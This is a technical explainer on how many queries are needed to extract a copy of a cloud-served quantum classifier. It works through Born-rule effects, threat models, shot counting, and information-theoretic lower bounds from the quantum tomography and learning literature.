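# How many queries it takes to copy a quantum classifier: lower bounds on model extraction

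## What a cloud quantum classifier reveals and what counts as copying it

A quantum classifier is a machine-learning model that runs at least partly on a quantum computer and sorts inputs into categories, such as honest and fraudulent payments. A company that has trained one can keep the circuit private and sell its answers through a cloud interface. Model extraction means building a working copy from those answers alone. How many answers this takes is as much a mathematical question as a security one. The mathematical analysis can be taken further than usual for quantum models because the laws of measurement fix the general form of their answers.

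Model extraction began with ordinary machine learning. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out models through prediction interfaces, typically for a fee per query, and customers see inputs and outputs but not the parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers send chosen inputs, record the responses, train a substitute model on them, and use what they have learned to pick better inputs. Simple models can be solved exactly. A logistic regression on ten features returns a probability p, and log(p/(1 − p)) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so eleven well-chosen queries are enough to find the ten weights and the constant. Large models are harder to recover exactly, but the survey reports reconstructed financial risk models and a low-cost imitation with performance close to GPT-3.5's. It also lists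 as an open problem that existing frameworks cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

Owners of quantum models would have a lot to lose from copying because training is expensive. Kundu and Ghosh (2024), in *Security Concerns in Quantum Machine Learning as a Service*, put IBM's price for quantum processor time at $1.60 per second, at least 2,300 times the price of a high-performance graphics processor. Training takes hundreds of passes over the data, each with thousands of circuit executions, and each execution takes thousands of trials. A thief who can build a copy from a modest number of answers avoids most of that cost.

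### Qubits, states and the Born rule

A classical bit is 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*). A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. This number is the dimension d, so four qubits have d = 16. A run that measures all four qubits gives just one four-bit string, so nobody can read the sixteen amplitudes off the machine.

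Between preparation and measurement, the machine applies gates. A one-qubit gate rotates the qubit's state, and a two-qubit gate can entangle the qubits, so that neither can be fully described on its own. A noiseless sequence of gates can be represented by a single d × d unitary matrix U. Unitary means that multiplying U by its conjugate transpose U† gives the identity, so the operation is reversible.

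A list of amplitudes can describe the state of a perfect machine, but describing a noisy one requires a density matrix, written ρ. Suppose a faulty device flips a fair coin and prepares |0⟩ or |1⟩ accordingly. No single list of amplitudes describes its output. For a definite state, the entry of ρ in row j and column k is the jth amplitude times the complex conjugate of the kth. For a random mixture, ρ is the average of these matrices, weighted by the probability of each state. The coin-flip device has ½ in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere, while the equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩ has ½ in all four entries. Measuring either one directly gives 0 half the time, so this measurement can't distinguish them. If the machine first applies a Hadamard gate (the standard gate for making and unmaking equal superpositions), the superposition gives 0 every time and the coin flip still gives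 0 half the time, because their off-diagonal entries differ.

The Born rule gives the probability of each measurement outcome for a density matrix ρ. Each outcome has a matrix P and occurs with probability tr(Pρ), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

### One query, folded into one matrix

One example is a four-qubit yes-or-no classifier, simplified from one that Kundu and Ghosh diagram gate by gate. Ordinary software first reduces the customer's record to four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and scales them to lie between 0 and 2π. The quantum computer starts four qubits in |0⟩, applies a Hadamard gate to each, and rotates qubit i about the z axis by the angle xᵢ. The resulting quantum state, ρ(x), encodes the data. The computer then applies the secret part of the classifier, a block of entangling gates and eight rotations whose angles the owner found by training. Finally, it measures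 one qubit, and a 1 means "yes".

Su, He and colleagues (2026), in *From membership privacy leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning*, write this pipeline as three equations, for the encoding, the circuit and the average reading of each qubit. They assume definite states, but the step to density matrices is short. The circuit turns ρ(x) into Uρ(x)U†. Let P be the matrix for the outcome "the chosen qubit reads 1". By the Born rule the probability of "yes" is

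f(x) = tr(P U ρ(x) U†).

A trace does not change when the last factor moves to the front, so

f(x) = tr(U†PU ρ(x)) = tr(E ρ(x)), with E = U†PU.

The matrix E is called an effect. It equals its own conjugate transpose, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 because every state must get a valid probability. In the noiseless example, eight eigenvalues are 1 and eight are 0. Noise moves them inward by replacing the unitary with a channel, the most general physical process from input states to output states. The same method still works, and the result is still an effect. Razavi-Far and colleagues give typical qubit error rates of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, so an attacker copies the effect that a real service exposes, which differs somewhat from the one its owner designed.

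A 16 × 16 matrix of this kind is specified by 256 real numbers, 16 on the diagonal and two for each of the 120 complex entries above it. The entries below the diagonal repeat those above. In general the count is d², or 4ⁿ for n qubits, which is about 1.1 trillion at twenty qubits. The owner of the four-qubit model chose only eight angles, so an attacker who knows the layout of the gates has eight unknowns to find, while one who assumes nothing about the circuit has 256. Much of the disagreement between pessimistic and optimistic query counts arises because the theorems make different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

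A customer who can send only data cannot prepare every possible state. The encoding gives qubit i the density matrix ½(I + cos xᵢ X + sin xᵢ Y), where I is the identity and X and Y are two of the three standard Pauli matrices. The third, Z, never appears. Multiplying out four qubits with three available matrices each gives 3⁴ = 81 independent terms, so the answers depend on only 81 of the 256 numbers needed to write E in products of Pauli matrices. A copy can have the other 175 wrong and still match the service on every input this customer can send.

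Many designs also add classical software after the measurement. If that software processes each run's bit string separately, E can include its effect. Su and colleagues describe a machine that instead averages the readings first, then passes them through a linear layer and a softmax, the usual function for turning scores into class probabilities. The output is no longer linear in ρ(x). With two classes this does little to protect the owner, because the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is linear in ρ(x), so the attacker can undo the softmax just as with logistic regression. The owner hides more by returning only the class label.

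### Who attacks, and for what

The attacker is an outsider with an account. In Su and colleagues' formalisation for a quantum service, the attacker can query the model and see classical outputs, but cannot see or control the gate layout, the trained angles or the measurement procedure. They call the model "gray-box" because the outputs can be fairly rich. Razavi-Far and colleagues would call an attacker with only inputs and outputs "black-box", as opposed to a white-box attacker who knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data.

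Other people can steal a quantum model too. Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled Threats*, list a co-tenant who picks up stray signals on a shared machine and an insider at the cloud provider who tampers with the software. They say that studies of quantum machine-learning security often analyse each attack in isolation and assume the attacker has unrealistic capabilities. Kundu and Ghosh point out that a firm without its own quantum hardware must hand its circuit to whoever runs the machine. Neither query bounds nor the no-cloning theorem, which forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, applies to these cases. Su and colleagues rightly cite the theorem as a reason why outsiders cannot inspect the state halfway through a run, but it doesn't protect the trained angles, which are ordinary numbers in a file that an employee can copy.

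The outsider's target depends on the classifier's design. In the example it is a measurement, the effect E. Some classifiers instead store a reference state |φ⟩ for a class and score each input by its overlap with that state, tr(|φ⟩⟨φ| ρ(x)). The stored state then serves as the effect, so learning one means learning the other. If a service returns a processed quantum state without measuring it, the target is a channel. If the gate layout is public, or easy to guess because everyone uses the same few templates, only the circuit parameters are secret. A more cautious assumption leaves the layout unknown too and limits only the gate count G, the number of two-qubit gates. When nothing limits the circuit, the natural attack is tomography, which means learning a full description of an unknown state, measurement or channel from repeated use.

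Services also differ in what they return. The least informative answer is a single label from a single run. More commonly, the service averages many runs and returns a probability or the most probable label. In the set-up of Su and colleagues, the raw answer is a table of bit-string counts, which reveals the readings of all the qubits and so gives information about several effects at once. Theorists also consider services that return a quantum state, which the attacker can store and measure jointly with others. This would need a quantum link between provider and customer, which an ordinary web interface lacks. The assumption is still useful for lower bounds, because an attacker who gets only the labels read from those states needs at least as many uses as one who gets the states themselves.

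### Queries, shots and computing time

Queries, shots and computing time are easy to confuse. A query is one request to the served model on one input. A shot is one run of the circuit, ending in one measurement outcome. Computing time is the time the attacker then takes to turn the records into a model.

A probability returned by the classifier is an average over shots, so it has statistical noise. If the true probability is f and the machine takes N shots, the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/N), which is at most 1/(2√N). With 1,024 shots that is at most 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the shots. The customer sees such an answer as one query, but the machine has used the secret effect 1,024 times, and theorems about unknown states and measurements usually count every use. Reading a lower bound of one million uses as one million requests would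 therefore overstate the protection about a thousandfold. At 1,024 shots per request, the bound rules out success only with fewer than 977 requests.

The provider sets the number of shots, which gives it some control over what leaks. Su and colleagues studied a related attack, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. In their simulations, a suitably low shot count masked the traces of membership with only a small loss of accuracy. They let the attacker query each record just once, because repeated queries would have averaged the noise away. Someone copying a model can repeat queries unless the provider prevents it.

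An attack that needs few queries can still require too much computation to be feasible, even for a small circuit. With accurate probabilities and inputs of every kind, a laptop can find the 256 numbers of E immediately by solving linear equations. At twenty qubits the equations are still linear, but the unknown matrix fills almost nine terabytes. An attacker who knows the gate layout has far fewer unknowns, but the equations then involve products of sines and cosines of the gate angles. Searching for angles that fit the record may be infeasible even when the record contains enough information.

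### When a copy counts as good

The most ambitious goal is to recover the parameters themselves, but attackers often don't need them. A commercial rival, for example, only needs to copy the function rather than the gates. Recovering the parameters is also sometimes impossible. If the last gate before the reading rotates a qubit about the z axis, its angle doesn't affect any outcome, so no number of queries will reveal it. Different circuits can also have exactly the same E.

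Worst-case error is the largest gap between the original's probability and the copy's, |f(x) − f′(x)|, over all allowed inputs. If every quantum state is allowed, it equals the largest absolute eigenvalue of E − E′, where E′ is the copy's effect. Average-case error is the mean gap over a stated distribution of inputs, and it can be much smaller. Suppose that on one state v the original returns "yes" with certainty and the copy returns "no" with certainty, but the two agree on every state orthogonal to v. The worst-case error is 1, but the mean error over random pure states is 1/d, which is one sixteenth for four qubits and less than one in a million for twenty. So even if a theorem shows that worst-case copying takes exponentially many queries, there can still be a copy that takes few queries and whose errors almost no customer would notice.

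Matching labels is the loosest of the usual standards and the closest to classical practice, where Zhao and colleagues define fidelity as how closely the substitute matches the target. Two classifiers can agree on a label even when their probabilities are far apart. With a threshold of 0.5, an original that gives 0.99 and a copy that gives 0.51 both answer "yes", despite a gap of 0.48. They can also disagree when their probabilities are nearly equal, as with 0.51 and 0.49. The value of label agreement therefore depends on how many inputs fall near the threshold, and that number depends more on the customers' data than on the quantum circuit.

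### Whether anyone sells such a classifier

In August 2024 Kundu and Ghosh called the move to hosting quantum models in the cloud "imminent", but by late 2026 the companies in this market were mostly selling other services, such as machine time. In August, Swain (2026) reported in *Oracle set to bring quantum computing to OCI for hybrid AI workloads* that Oracle plans to offer cloud access to Helios, a Quantinuum quantum computer. LUMI AI Factory (2026), a European supercomputing programme, opened its first quantum services in October, offering access to infrastructure and help from experts. Customers of these services bring their own circuits, so there is no secret for them to extract.

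The nearest thing to a served quantum classifier is a Multiverse Computing product that joined IBM's catalogue of ready-made functions in November 2024. IBM Quantum's *Singularity Machine Learning* guide describes a "predict" command that returns labels and probabilities, which is the interface an extraction attacker would want. But customers create the classifier and train it on their own data, and the trained model appears as a file in their own storage area. The classifier may not be very quantum when it answers queries, either. According to IBM Quantum's *Multiverse Singularity Machine Learning API reference*, it is a committee of standard models, by default small decision trees, which decide by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The quantum computer helps during training, when an optimisation algorithm improves the mix of models. Access is also limited. Makhana Mornings'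 *LTM puts a reusable quantum tool inside IBM’s catalogue* (2026) reported in November that the catalogue was still a beta service on paid plans, with billing per workload.

Kipu Quantum, a Berlin company, has moved further away from running a circuit live for each customer query. Its Rimay service, announced in February (The Quantum Insider, *Kipu Quantum Launches Rimay Quantum Feature Extraction Service*, 2026), uses IBM processors to compute extra data features for classical models to learn from. In May the company removed the quantum processor from prediction altogether. Flores-Garrigós, Alvarado Barrios and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Off-line quantum-advantage feature extraction for industrial production*. Every data point needs a fresh quantum state and hundreds of measurements, obtained through a queue shared with other users, which is "simply not viable" for a company with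 millions of transactions a month. Kipu therefore runs only a sample of the data on the quantum machine, typically a fifth of the training set (Quantum Computing Report, *Kipu Quantum Launches Hybrid Framework to Enable Offline Inference*), and fits a classical surrogate that handles everything afterwards. On a satellite-image benchmark, the surrogate reached 87% accuracy, the same as the full quantum pipeline, compared with 84% for a classical baseline.

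Firms can already serve a secret quantum classifier through PLANQK, a platform for quantum software that lets users upload quantum code, run it as a managed service and publish it on a marketplace. A firm could also sell access to a trained circuit privately, without advertising it. But none of the commercial offers above lets strangers query a provider's own trained circuit, so "quantum machine learning as a service" in that strict sense was still mostly a research assumption in late 2026. Kipu's reasoning also suggests that the first widely used products may never match this assumption. If live quantum runs cost too much for prediction, customers will query a classical surrogate, which a thief can copy with the methods that already work on classical models.

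## How a lower bound on queries is proved

Proving that a hundred queries are too few to copy a classifier means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. This is harder than proving that a thousand are enough, which takes only one method that works. The standard proof applies to every method because it doesn't depend on how the attacker works. It divides the amount of information a good copy requires by the most a single answer can supply to get a minimum number of queries.

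### Turning copying into a guessing game

The proof begins with a list of M candidate models, any of which the provider might be serving. The list is chosen so that any two candidates differ by more than 2ε, where ε is the error allowed in the copy. Mathematicians call such a list a packing.

Suppose an attacker builds a copy within ε of the served model. Any two candidates are more than 2ε apart, so every other candidate is more than ε from the copy, and the attacker can identify the served model by picking the candidate nearest to the copy. This step appears as a lemma, "tomography implies identification", in *Optimal learning of quantum channels in diamond distance* (Mele and Bittel, 2025). A method that can copy every model in the class can therefore identify the served candidate with the same number of queries and at least the same chance of success, so a lower bound on the queries needed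 for identification also applies to copying.

The distance between candidates must be measured the same way as the copy's error. For worst-case error, two candidates need to differ on only one input. For average-case error, they must differ on average over the input distribution, which usually allows fewer candidates and gives a weaker bound.

Longer lists give stronger bounds. If the model has p independent parameters, each can take roughly 1/ε distinguishable values, so the list's length M grows like (1/ε)ᵖ and log M like p log(1/ε). Proofs rarely write the list out. *Sample-optimal tomography of quantum states* (Haah, Harrow and colleagues, 2015) adds candidates at random. If a random candidate has a probability of at most ζ of being too close to any given earlier one, then a list with fewer than 1/ζ members can always be extended. For quantum states of dimension d, the paper shows that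 ζ can be as small as exp(−d²/32), so a list of exp(d²/32) well-separated states must exist.

### The information an attacker needs

Suppose the provider picks one of the M candidates at random and serves it. *Lower Bounds for Learning Quantum States with Single-Copy Measurements* (2022) treats this kind of problem as communication, where the choice of candidate is Alice's message and Bob, the attacker, has to decode it from the answers he gets. The message is log₂ M bits long, so Bob must receive log₂ M bits to always name the right candidate.

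Fano's inequality extends this to an attacker who is sometimes wrong. If the guess is wrong with probability δ, the remaining uncertainty about the served candidate is at most

h(δ) + δ log₂(M − 1),

where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) is the binary entropy, which never exceeds one bit. The first term is the doubt about whether the guess is right. The second is the doubt about which of the other candidates is the true one if it is wrong. Subtracting this from log₂ M shows that the attacker must have obtained at least (1 − δ) log₂ M − 1 bits. For a success rate of two thirds, that is two thirds of log₂ M, less one bit.

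A yes-or-no label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, even when the attacker chooses each input based on earlier answers. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly gives a full bit, and any other question gives less. The total information is the sum of what each answer adds to the answers before it, so it is at most one bit per label. An attacker who receives only labels therefore needs at least (1 − δ) log₂ M − 1 of them.

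An even simpler argument works for labels and gives a slightly better result. N labels can form at most 2ᴺ different records, and the attacker makes one guess per record. The probability of guessing a randomly chosen candidate correctly is therefore at most 2ᴺ/M.

### A circuit with 32 angles

Take a four-qubit circuit with two layers. Each layer has a ring of four entangling gates with one adjustable angle each, followed by a rotation of every qubit about the z, y and z axes in turn, which takes three angles per qubit. That makes 16 angles per layer and 32 in all. If the owner stores each angle in 8 bits, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible circuits, and an attacker who knows the layout has at most 32 × 8 = 256 bits to find. (It is a coincidence that the effect E of a four-qubit classifier also has 256 entries.)

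If every setting gives distinguishable answers, the attacker needs about 256 one-bit labels. With 255 labels, the chance of identifying the right setting is at most a half, and with 246 it is at most one in a thousand. Fano's inequality alone would only show that a success rate of two thirds requires at least 170 labels.

A service that returns the frequency of "yes" over S shots has S + 1 possible answers, so each answer carries at most log₂(S + 1) bits. At 1,024 shots that is 10 bits, and the minimum falls to 26 queries. The attacker would actually need more, because sampling noise makes nearby probabilities hard to tell apart. The standard error is up to 1/64, so an answer can distinguish only about √S = 32 levels of probability. That is five bits per answer, which raises the requirement to around fifty queries.

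Redundant angles lower the figure. If the service reads only the first qubit, the final rotations of the other three don't affect the answer, and neither does the last z rotation of the first. Those ten angles account for 80 bits, which leaves at most 176 to find. There are smaller redundancies too. For instance, two different settings of the three angles produce the same rotation of a qubit, which removes one bit per rotation. Mele and Bittel make the same kind of correction for channels. They write a noisy process as a noiseless one on a larger system, part of which is then discarded. Rotating the discarded part doesn't change the channel, so they subtract those rotations from the parameter count.

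A thief who accepts some error also has less to learn. Moving one angle by a single 8-bit step changes any probability by at most 0.012. If the thief accepts a worst-case error of 0.05, candidates must be more than 0.1 apart to count as different. When only one angle varies, at most 28 of its 256 settings can be that far apart, so the angle contributes fewer than five bits instead of eight.

### When the answers are quantum states

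A service that returns quantum states might seem to escape this accounting, since the 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits are continuous numbers. Holevo's theorem limits how much of this anyone can read. It uses the von Neumann entropy S(ρ) = −tr(ρ log₂ ρ), which is zero for a definite state and n for n completely random qubits. If candidate x makes the service return the state ρₓ, no measurement can reveal more about x than

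χ = S(average of the ρₓ) − average of the S(ρₓ).

The n qubits returned by the service carry at most n bits, because their entropy never exceeds n. They often carry less. For example, if the service returns either |0⟩ or the equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, each half the time, χ is only 0.60 bits. An attacker who sends in half of an entangled state and keeps the other half can get up to 2n bits from n returned qubits through superdense coding.

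The attacker might also store the returned states, process them, feed them into later queries, and measure only at the end. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning Quantum Channels in Diamond Distance* (Oufkir and Girardi, 2026) handles this case by tracking the entropy from one query to the next. The attacker's own operations are the same whichever candidate the provider is serving, so they can't add information about which one it is. Only queries to the secret model can add information, and each adds a limited amount whatever the attacker did before.

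Mele and Bittel also cover adaptive attackers, without using entropy. If the secret is a matrix with D entries, the attacker's final state after Q queries depends on Q identical copies of that matrix. Because the copies are interchangeable, the possible final states lie in a space whose dimension is the binomial coefficient C(Q + D − 1, D − 1). The probability of naming the served candidate is at most this dimension divided by M. This bound is the quantum counterpart of the 2ᴺ/M limit for labels, and they prove that it holds even if the queries have no definite order in time.

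### Why precision costs 1/ε²

Because measurement outcomes are random, a precise copy takes many more queries than the arguments so far show. In those arguments, ε affects only the length of the list, so it contributes only a logarithm to the bound.

Suppose that on a certain input the served classifier says "yes" with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. A copy with error below ε would settle which, so copying the classifier is at least as hard as finding out which way a coin is biased. The same accounting gives the cost. With two candidates and a failure rate of one third, Fano's inequality requires 1 − h(1/3) = 0.082 bits. A single run supplies 1 − h(½ + ε), which is close to 2.9ε² bits when ε is small. Dividing gives

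N ≥ 0.028/ε².

At ε = 0.01 that is about 280 shots, and at ε = 0.001 about 28,000.

Mele and Bittel prove a lower bound using a classifier for which clever quantum inputs don't help. Its E is a diagonal matrix whose d entries are the unknown biases of d coins, one for each basis state. A superposition of basis states gives the same distribution of answers as a random choice among them, so every quantum strategy amounts to choosing coins and flipping them. Learning all d biases to within ε, with failure probability δ, takes on the order of (d/ε²) log(d/δ) runs. An attacker has to meet both this bound and the one from parameter counting, so the larger one sets the minimum.

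Some proofs make the two sources of difficulty multiply by packing the candidates so closely that each answer reveals very little. Haah, Harrow and colleagues use states that are all nearly random, with a parameter t that controls how far apart they are. The attacker has at least d²/32 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) to find, and each copy of the state carries at most t² nats. With t proportional to ε, the attacker needs at least on the order of d²/ε² copies. *Fast quantum measurement tomography with optimal error bounds* (2025) uses the same method for an unknown measurement, where the attacker's probes don't depend on earlier answers. There are on the order of d² bits to find and each use supplies at most on the order of ε²/d, so the attacker needs at least on the order of d³/ε² uses.

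### Telling nearly identical unitaries apart

The coin argument needs a secret with randomness in it, and a noiseless circuit that returns its output state has none. An attacker could run such a circuit many times in a row on the same qubits before measuring, so that a small difference builds up. The other main method of proof bounds how fast that difference can grow.

Let U and V be two unitaries that send any given state to outputs at most ε apart. The attacker uses one of them Q times, with any operations in between. Now imagine replacing U with V in one position at a time. Each replacement moves the final state by at most ε, because none of the later steps can increase the distance. After Q replacements, the two possible final states are at most Qε apart. Telling them apart with probability two thirds requires a distance of at least one third, so

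Q ≥ 1/(3ε).

At ε = 0.01 the minimum is 34 uses, compared with about 280 for the coin. Only an attacker who can feed the circuit's quantum output back into it gets the better scaling.

Haah, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Query-optimal estimation of unitary channels in diamond distance*, extend the idea from two unitaries to a large packing. They start with at least exp(d²/64) well-separated unitaries whose eigenvalues are all +1 or −1. They then raise each one to a small power, of order ε, which brings them all closer to the identity and so to each other. An attacker can imitate Q uses of one of these weakened unitaries with on the order of εQ uses of the original, but with a success probability that shrinks exponentially with εQ. Even this small probability is enough for the proof, because a blind guess would succeed only about once in exp(d²/64) attempts. So εQ must be at least of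 order d², which means Q must be at least of order d²/ε. The bound holds even if the attacker can run the secret circuit backwards.

### A missing logarithm

Dividing the information needed by the information per answer sometimes gives too low a bound. The best-studied case is learning from random labelled examples, where the learner doesn't choose the inputs. In *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016) consider a rule with k unknown labels. One input, whose label the learner already knows, appears with probability 1 − 4ε, and the k others split the remaining 4ε equally. A hypothesis with error at most ε must get at least three quarters of the k labels right, which requires on the order of k bits. Each classical example is informative with probability only 4ε, so the learner needs on the order of k/ε examples.

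A quantum example is a superposition of all the labelled inputs and can carry more information, up to order ε log(k/ε) bits. The division then gives a lower bound of only k/(ε log(k/ε)). Arunachalam and de Wolf called this logarithmic loss "inherent" in the information argument, and proved the full k/ε bound by instead analysing a particular measurement for identifying quantum states.

Bab Hadiashar, Nayak and Sinha (2023), in *Optimal lower bounds for Quantum Learning via Information Theory*, repaired the information argument. They traced the loss to the step that bounds the information in T examples by T times the information in one. This inequality is valid but loose when T is large. The first few examples may each carry the extra logarithmic factor, but there are only k bits to learn, so later examples increasingly repeat what the learner already has. They instead computed the entropy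 of the joint state of all T examples directly from its eigenvalues. This entropy is a negligible fraction of k whenever T is much smaller than k/ε, which restores the full bound.

The repair doesn't work everywhere. In the quantum coupon collector problem, the learner receives equal superpositions of the members of an unknown set and must identify the set. Bab Hadiashar and colleagues found a case in which the states have nearly the maximum Holevo information, but no measurement can reliably tell them all apart. Holevo's limit is then far above the information a learner can extract, so the resulting bound is too low. A logarithmic gap also remains in the channel bounds of Oufkir and Girardi. Bounds with such gaps are still valid, but the true minimum may be higher than they guarantee.

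### The hardest member of the class

Each of these theorems shows that any method using fewer than N queries fails on at least one model in a class. It doesn't show that N queries are enough, since proving that takes an algorithm or a separate counting argument based on covering nets. The theorems also don't show that the owner's model is one of the hard ones. The candidates in a packing are chosen because they are difficult to tell apart, and a classifier trained to spot fraudulent payments may not resemble them.

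No lower bound above zero is possible for one particular model, because a program that ignores the service and always prints the owner's circuit copies it perfectly without any queries. Nobody could write that program without already knowing the circuit, but an attacker may still have good guesses. The figure of 256 bits for the 32-angle circuit assumes that the attacker considers every setting equally likely. That would be reasonable if the owner had chosen the angles at random, but the owner trained them. If an attacker could train the same layout on similar public data and narrow the possibilities to a thousand settings, only ten bits would be left to find, and the argument would no longer rule out a copy after ten labels.

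## When the secret is a quantum state

Some quantum classifiers store what they have learned as a quantum state, such as the reference states mentioned earlier. *Quantum embeddings for machine learning* (2020) describes how to measure an input's overlap with a reference state using a SWAP test. The machine uses an extra qubit, placed between two Hadamard gates, to control a swap of the input state ρ(x) with the stored state φ. The extra qubit then reads 0 with probability

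P(0) = ½ + ½ tr(φ ρ(x)).

Wu, Zhou and colleagues use this test on four qubits in *Quantum Incremental Learning with Mixed State Prototypes* (2026). They store each class as a weighted mixture of pure states, so the owner can add a class without widening the circuit.

In another design, the trained model is a quantum state, and the customer's data x determine only how the machine measures it. *Shadows of quantum machine learning* (Jerbi, Gyurik and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "flipped" model and writes it as f(x) = tr(ρ(θ) O(x)). The secret angles θ specify the state ρ(θ), a public rule turns x into the observable O(x), and the trace of their product is the average measurement result. In both designs, each run uses up one copy of the secret state, so the machine must prepare another for the next run.

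### What the whole state costs

An attacker who wants a full description of the state has to find all its free parameters. Their number depends on the rank r, the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the density matrix. A pure state has rank 1, and a state with noise in every direction has rank d. Every density matrix of rank r equals AA† for some complex matrix A with d rows and r columns, which contains 2dr real numbers. Multiplying A on the right by an r × r unitary doesn't change AA†, so r² of these numbers are redundant, and requiring the trace to be 1 removes one more. That leaves 2dr − r² − 1 free parameters, which is always of order rd.

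The number of copies needed scales with the same count. Error is measured in trace distance, the largest difference in outcome probability that any yes-or-no measurement could show between the true state and the estimate. O'Donnell and Wright proved in 2016 that on the order of rd/ε² copies are enough to reach trace distance ε. Scharnhorst, Spilecki and Wright proved a matching lower bound in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum state tomography* (2025). The best previous general bound was smaller by a logarithmic factor. According to Mele and Bittel, reducing the failure probability to δ adds only log(1/δ)/ε² copies.

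Pure states also have a bound with no hidden constant. Given N copies of a random pure state, no method can produce estimates whose average fidelity (squared overlap with the true state) exceeds (N + 1)/(N + d). A fidelity of 0.99 corresponds to a trace distance of 0.1. Reaching it on average takes at least 1,484 copies for four qubits, about 101,000 for ten and 104 million for twenty, very close to d/ε². A bound on the average alone could still allow a method that is perfect 9,999 times out of 10,000 and useless once. Scharnhorst and colleagues ruled this out by also bounding higher powers of the fidelity.

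These counts allow the attacker to measure all the copies jointly, which requires a large quantum memory. Nayak and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Low-Rank Quantum State Tomography with Bounded-Sample Joint Measurements*, determined the cost when each measurement can act on at most t copies:

(rd/ε²) · max{1, r/√t}.

Measuring copies one at a time therefore takes on the order of r²d/ε² copies, even if the attacker chooses each measurement based on earlier results. For a pure state, this is no more than joint measurement requires, but for a full-rank state it is d times as many. If each measurement has only a few possible outcomes, as with a yes-or-no service, the bound rises to r²d²/ε². *Lower Bounds for Learning Quantum States with Single-Copy Measurements* proves this higher bound for measurements fixed in advance.

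The table gives the orders of magnitude for ε = 0.1, taking all hidden constants as 1.

| | 4 qubits | 10 qubits | 20 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, pure state | 30 | 2,046 | 2.1 million |
| Parameters, any state | 255 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Copies, pure state | 1,600 | 102,400 | 105 million |
| Copies, any state, measured jointly | 25,600 | 105 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Copies, any state, one at a time | 409,600 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
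| Copies, pure state, yes-or-no outcomes | 25,600 | 105 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Copies, any state, yes-or-no outcomes | 6.6 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Real states often fall between these extremes. Nayak and Zhou mention a reconstructed state of eight ions, with d = 256, that had 99% of its weight on 11 eigenvectors. A rank-11 state of this dimension has 5,510 parameters, compared with 65,535 for an unrestricted state.

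Copying a classifier can be easier than learning its state. If the reference state is pure and customers can send any input, the worst-case error in the overlap equals the trace distance, so a worst-case copy requires tomography. If the reference state is mixed, the error can be much smaller than the trace distance. Suppose φ is spread evenly over eight of the sixteen dimensions of a four-qubit system, and the thief's φ′ over the other eight. Their trace distance is 1, the largest possible, but for any input, the overlaps with φ and φ′ differ by at most 1/8.

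### Predicting most answers

A thief may be satisfied with a copy that is right on most of the inputs customers send. In *The Learnability of Quantum States* (2007), Aaronson proved that the number of examples needed to learn such a copy grows only linearly with the number of qubits, whatever the state. The measurements E₁, …, Eₘ are drawn independently from some distribution, which the learner doesn't need to know. The learner finds any state σ that fits the results and uses it to predict the results of other measurements from that distribution.

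The proof relies on a limit on random access codes. Such a code stores k bits in n qubits so that a reader can recover any one bit of their choice, though usually not all of them. If each bit comes out wrong with probability at most p, then

n ≥ (1 − h(p)) k,

where h is the binary entropy. Twenty qubits can therefore hold at most 37 bits at 90% reliability, or 688 bits at 60%. The 2²⁰ amplitudes don't help, because a measurement that reveals one bit disturbs the others.

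Aaronson used this limit to bound the fat-shattering dimension, which measures how flexible a set of models is. Take k measurements and give each a threshold αᵢ. The states fat-shatter these measurements with margin γ if, for every one of the 2ᵏ patterns of high and low, some state has tr(Eᵢρ) at least γ above the threshold wherever the pattern is high and at least γ below it wherever the pattern is low. The fat-shattering dimension is the largest k for which such a set exists. A shattered set is a random access code, since each pattern is a string of k bits and measuring Eᵢ gives a noisy reading of bit i. The limit on codes then gives

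k = O(n/γ²).

Past that size, states can't produce every pattern, so the answers already seen restrict later ones. Standard theorems from classical learning theory convert the dimension into a number of examples. Cheng, Hsieh and Yeh (2015), in *The Learnability of Unknown Quantum Measurements*, reached the same bound for states without using the coding limit. Their bound on the dimension is of order d/γ² for an unknown measurement, compared with (log d)/γ² for a state.

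Suppose the learner finds a σ that matches every training probability to within η. Aaronson's theorem promises that σ will also be right to within γ on all but a fraction β of future measurements, with probability 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (K/β) · [ n/(γ − η)² · log²( n/((γ − η)β) ) + log(1/δ) ],

where K is an unspecified constant. This version grows slightly faster than linearly in n. The strictly linear version depends much more steeply on accuracy, roughly as n/(γ⁴β⁴).

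For twenty qubits, with γ = β = 0.1, η = 0.05, constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, the formula gives about 5.5 million different measurements. Estimating each probability takes about 6,200 shots, for a total of 34 billion shots. The table's figures for full tomography with yes-or-no measurements are about 3,000 times higher for a pure state and much higher than that for a mixed one. Going from twenty to forty qubits multiplies the total for prediction by only about two and a half, but the tomography figure for a pure state by a trillion.

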